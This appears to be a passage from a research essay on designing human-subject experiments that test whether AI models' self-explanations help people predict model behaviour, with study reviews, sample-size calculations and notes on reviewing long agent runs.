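An explanation that makes people agree with the model more often will help them if the model is usually right and hurt them if it is usually wrong. Researchers tend to choose questions on which the model makes many mistakes, so that they have enough mistakes to study. In the experiments where Kim, Palod, Cohen and their colleagues compared types of help, the model was right only 50% or 60% of the time. The models people use now are right far more often on many everyday questions.

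A rough estimate from Kim and colleagues' figures is that people who saw only sources would be more accurate overall than those who saw only explanations if the model was right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, those who saw only explanations would be more accurate. With a model that was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 72% of the time with explanations and 63% with the answer alone. These estimates assume that people would keep agreeing with the model at the same rates.

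But anyone who copied that model would score 90%. The explanations would help only by making people copy it more often, and people would still accept most of its mistakes. Real users would probably also learn to trust a better model more, with or without explanations. Fok and Weld question whether a person in this position provides meaningful oversight, and ask whether it would be better to let the AI work alone.

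They also object to judging whether people were right to rely on a model by whether its answer was correct. If a person is right 60% of the time on a task and a model is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible to accept the model's answer even when it is wrong. By the same reasoning, most people in the LSAT experiment should have copied the model, since they scored below its score of 60%. Only the group that read the model's explanations gained from using their own judgement.

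## What would a good test with human users look like?

A good test would have several hundred people predict a model's answers to new questions after reading the model's own explanations, explanations from someone else, or no explanations. It would include enough questions that a few odd ones could not change the result, and it would count how often explanations made predictions worse as well as better. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the closest study so far, had only 28 participants. Much of this design comes from an older experiment on simpler models.

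### The classic before-and-after test

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested explanations of small neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five methods produced the explanations. LIME, for example, lists the words or facts that counted for and against an answer, with a weight for each. Prototype shows a similar case that the model uses for comparison, and Composite combines the other four methods.

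In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the model's answer and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's answer to the edited version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original answer. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions with no explanation in view.

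The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. It divides the same 2,166 responses in two ways, by subject and by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
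| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME's on income records and Prototype's on the counterfactual test, were statistically significant. Even those may be false positives, because 20 comparisons would produce about one on average if no method worked. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would guess correctly.

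Any improvement in the second round of Hase and Bansal's study could come from the explanations or from the students attempting the same questions again. Hase and Bansal attribute it to the explanations because they say nothing else changed between rounds, but no group had a second attempt without explanations. Hong and Roth's study has the same weakness.

### Separating explanations from practice

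Practice can greatly improve people's performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people check code that an AI agent had written. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. The researchers varied which tasks came first, so easier tasks do not explain the improvement. A rise of 24 percentage points would be much larger than the effect of most explanations.

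A better design starts everyone on ten questions without explanations, to measure how well each person predicts the model unaided. The researchers then assign people at random to groups, and each person predicts the model's answers to 25 new counterfactuals in a random order. Nobody sees a question twice, and every group gets the same amount of practice. Giving each person some questions with explanations and some without would require fewer people, but what they learn about the model from the explanations may also help them on the questions without explanations.

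### Four groups

One group of participants would see only the model's answers. The other groups would also read an explanation from the model itself, from another model or from a person. All the explanations should support the same answer and be about the same length, and participants should not know who wrote them.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Model's own explanation and none | Whether the model's explanations help its users |
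| Another model's explanation and none | Whether general information about the subject helps |
| Model's own explanation and another model's | Whether the model's explanations contain something specific to it |
| Human-written explanation and the model's own | How much room there is for improvement |

The human writers should first study a few hundred of the model's past answers, none of them from the test. If their explanations help readers predict the model and the model's own explanations do not, the problem is the model's explanations. If neither helps, the model may be too erratic to predict, or readers may be unable to use explanations of this kind. The study by Chen and colleagues could not make this comparison because its human writers were explaining their own answers.

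### Predicting the model instead of answering the question

A capable model is right so often that participants can predict most of its answers by answering the questions themselves. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the model, so a participant who always predicted the correct answer would score 50%. They also made half of the counterfactuals change the model's answer, so a participant who always repeated the model's original answer would also score 50%.

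A balanced set of questions makes the model look less reliable than it is, so researchers should also estimate how accurately people would predict its answers in ordinary use. If people correctly predict 70% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, they will score 60% on a balanced set, but 68% if the model is right nine times out of ten. Researchers could also ask participants for their own answers after the test, to see how often they had assumed that the model agreed with them.

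Performing well with a model does not prove that someone understands it. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 people estimated bicycle rentals with help from a statistical model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Participants' estimates were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model's. But participants correctly answered only about 48% of multiple-choice questions about how the model worked, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They may have beaten the model partly by using common sense about when people cycle.

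Knowledge of the subject also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Researchers should recruit people who would use the model, such as doctors for a medical one, and give each group the same mix of experts and novices. Finding out whether explanations help novices more than experts needs a larger study, because detecting a 5-point difference between their gains takes about four times as many people as detecting a 5-point gain overall.

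### How many people?

Hong and Roth collected 700 predictions without explanations and 700 with them, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. If every prediction were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

standard error = √(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 2-point rise, from about −3 to +7 points, so the result is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a worthwhile benefit.

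To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size, a study would need this many predictions in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.614 × 0.386 + 0.634 × 0.366) / 0.02² ≈ 9,200

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection, known as power.

A good test would be able to detect the smallest gain that would matter to users. A 5-point rise in accuracy would remove about an eighth of their errors, and AI predictors have gained roughly 5 to 12 points from explanations. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 1,440 independent predictions per group.

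#### Predictions that are not independent

One person's predictions tend to resemble each other, because some people are better at the task. The number of predictions required rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of predictions per person and ρ is the correlation between predictions by the same person. If each person makes 25 predictions and the correlation is a modest 0.05, the design effect is 2.2. Each group then needs about 3,170 predictions instead of 1,440, which takes 127 people.

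A test is more precise if the same person answers the same question before and after reading an explanation, because differences in skill and difficulty largely cancel out. The precision then depends on how many guesses change. Suppose explanations turn 11% of guesses from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong. About 3,900 pairs of guesses would be enough to detect the 2-point gain, and Hong and Roth's interval would narrow to between −1 and +5 points. But the researchers would need a control group that also answered twice, to measure the effect of practice.

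Answers to the same question are also clustered, since everyone who reads the same misleading explanation may make the same mistake. If the benefit of an explanation varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error with 50 explained questions would be at least 5.5 points, however many people took part. With 300 questions and the same assumptions about people, a study would need about 220 people per group to detect a 5-point gain.

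Hase and Bansal accounted for both kinds of clustering. They repeatedly drew random samples of their students and questions, recalculated the change in accuracy each time, and used the spread of the results as the margin of error.

A study of this size would be too small to show whether the model's own explanations are better than another model's. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models, AI predictors kept about nine tenths of the benefit. If people gained 5 points from the model's own explanations and 4.5 from another's, detecting the difference would take about 140,000 predictions per group. Researchers could add counterfactuals that the two models answer differently, where knowledge specific to one model should matter most. They should score these separately, because the difference would be larger on these questions than in ordinary use.

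### What to measure

The main result should compare how accurately people predict the model's decisions when they see its own explanations and when they see none. The researchers should commit to this comparison before collecting data. Three other measures would show whether a gain in accuracy is safe to rely on.

Participants should state the chance that each guess is right, from 50% to 100%. If their estimates average 85% but they are right 63% of the time, they are overconfident by 22 percentage points. Hong and Roth used a scale of 1 to 5, which shows that confidence rose but not how far it exceeded accuracy, because a rating like "confident" does not correspond to any particular percentage.

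An average gain in accuracy can hide many cases where explanations make people's predictions worse. If explanations raise accuracy by 10 points on four fifths of the questions and lower it by 20 points on the rest, the overall gain is still 4 points. Before the study, trained annotators should use Chen and colleagues' entailment rule to mark the counterfactuals for which the explanation implies the wrong answer. The researchers can then measure how far accuracy falls on those questions. If they instead picked questions after seeing where people did worse, they would include some where accuracy fell by chance.

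**Transfer.** The counterfactuals should include close and distant cases, such as a patient who differs in one fact and a patient who differs in many. A final round should remove the explanations and use new inputs, to test whether people have formed a lasting mental model. This round would be much like Hase and Bansal's forward test, in which no explanation method clearly helped. Some of their students struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, so a poor result may reflect poor memory as well as poor explanations.

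### Summaries and advice

In their test of news summaries and medical advice, Limpijankit and colleagues checked how many of an explanation's points appeared in the model's output for each counterfactual. They included a counterfactual only if it contained everything the explanation relied on. 74 of 76 news articles met this rule, but only 52 of 90 medical questions did. An explanation that cites nasal discharge, frequent sneezing and symptoms lasting over three months gives little idea of what the model will tell someone who has only a runny nose.

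The students who checked the explanations found them much more reliable for news than for medical advice. A larger test with GPT-4 Turbo as the checker gave a similar result, with three models scoring 66% to 93% for news and 46% to 66% for medical advice. In that test, chain-of-thought explanations of news summaries did better than post-hoc ones for all three models, the reverse of the students' result. The students checked only 15 explanations of each type, too few to settle which is better.

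When the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation to work from, precision was 100%. A model that follows its explanation therefore gets a perfect score with this method, but the method does not require anyone to make a prediction.

A better test would show people a list of possible points before they see the model's reply. For the person with chest pain who has started taking a caffeine supplement, the list might include "stop the supplement", "warm up for longer" and "see a doctor". Participants would mark the points they expected, with or without seeing the model's explanation. About half of the points should not appear in the model's reply, or people could score well by marking everything. Taking those points from other models' replies would keep them plausible.

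Shorter answers can be compared more simply. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* checked whether the AI predictor's answers matched the model's exactly and how much their words overlapped. These measures suit names and dates, but they would rate "stop the supplement" and "give up the caffeine pills" as almost unrelated.

### Follow-up questions in conversation

Someone puzzled by an explanation can usually ask the model another question. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) tested whether conversation helps, with human experts answering in place of the system. Participants saw explanations of three neural networks and had to choose the one that would be most accurate on new data. All three networks gave the same answers to the same inputs but for different reasons, so participants had to understand the explanations to choose well. They understood the explanations significantly better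 after talking to the experts.

In their bicycle study, Kruschel and colleagues gave one group a chatbot and the other a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups also saw charts of how the model worked. The chatbot group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, and the other group answered 47% correctly. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change this, but with 42 people they could not rule out a difference of about 10 points. Participants also made little use of the help, and the study had no comparison group without it.

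Neither experiment had a language model explain its own answers. A test of such explanations should give three groups of users the same amount of time. One would read a fixed explanation, another would question the model about its answer, and the third would try the model on inputs they choose, without asking for reasons. The third group matters because users who try new cases can see how the model responds to them. If questioning the model doesn't help users predict it any better than this, its explanations may not be worth their time.

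The researchers should keep the counterfactuals hidden until the conversation is over, or participants could ask the model about them. The model should then answer them in a new conversation, because its earlier replies could influence its answers. Each participant would have a different conversation and receive different explanations, so the results would probably vary more and require a larger sample.

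### Long tasks

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task such as writing a program or reviewing research papers, and users often read only its summary. Recent studies have tested whether people can review this work, rather than whether they can predict what the agent would do next.

In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed long agent runs with a standard chat display and with one that mapped the agent's decisions. Participants reported that the map helped them understand the decisions, but the study did not test whether their understanding was correct. In a later trial, one participant had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the map showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the data it needed.

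*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately twelve people judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. They used a standard display and a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the standard display and 4.8 with the new one. Many participants did the task themselves in a web browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

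Dissanayake and colleagues found similar overconfidence. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

Researchers can ask objective questions even about long runs. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered 14 or 15 factual questions about each run, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. To test prediction, researchers could pause a run before an important decision and ask participants what the agent would do if, say, a file were missing. They could then remove the file and restart the agent from that point several times.

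One group could read the agent's own summary, and another could read an explanation built from the record of its actions. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build such explanations from a report that links each claim about the agent's progress to a recorded step. People rated these explanations more faithful and complete than those from a language model that had simply read the record, but nobody tested whether they made the agent easier to predict.

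Such a study would be expensive because each participant could review only a few runs. It would also need many different runs, since tasks vary so much. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task.

Users who only want to know what a model will do may not need an explanation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained programs to forecast a model's behaviour from a single piece of its reasoning. These forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. If people also did worse than a forecaster, they might be missing useful information in the reasoning. But the forecasters performed well only when they started as copies of the model, so some of their advantage may come from the model's weights, which readers of the text can't see.
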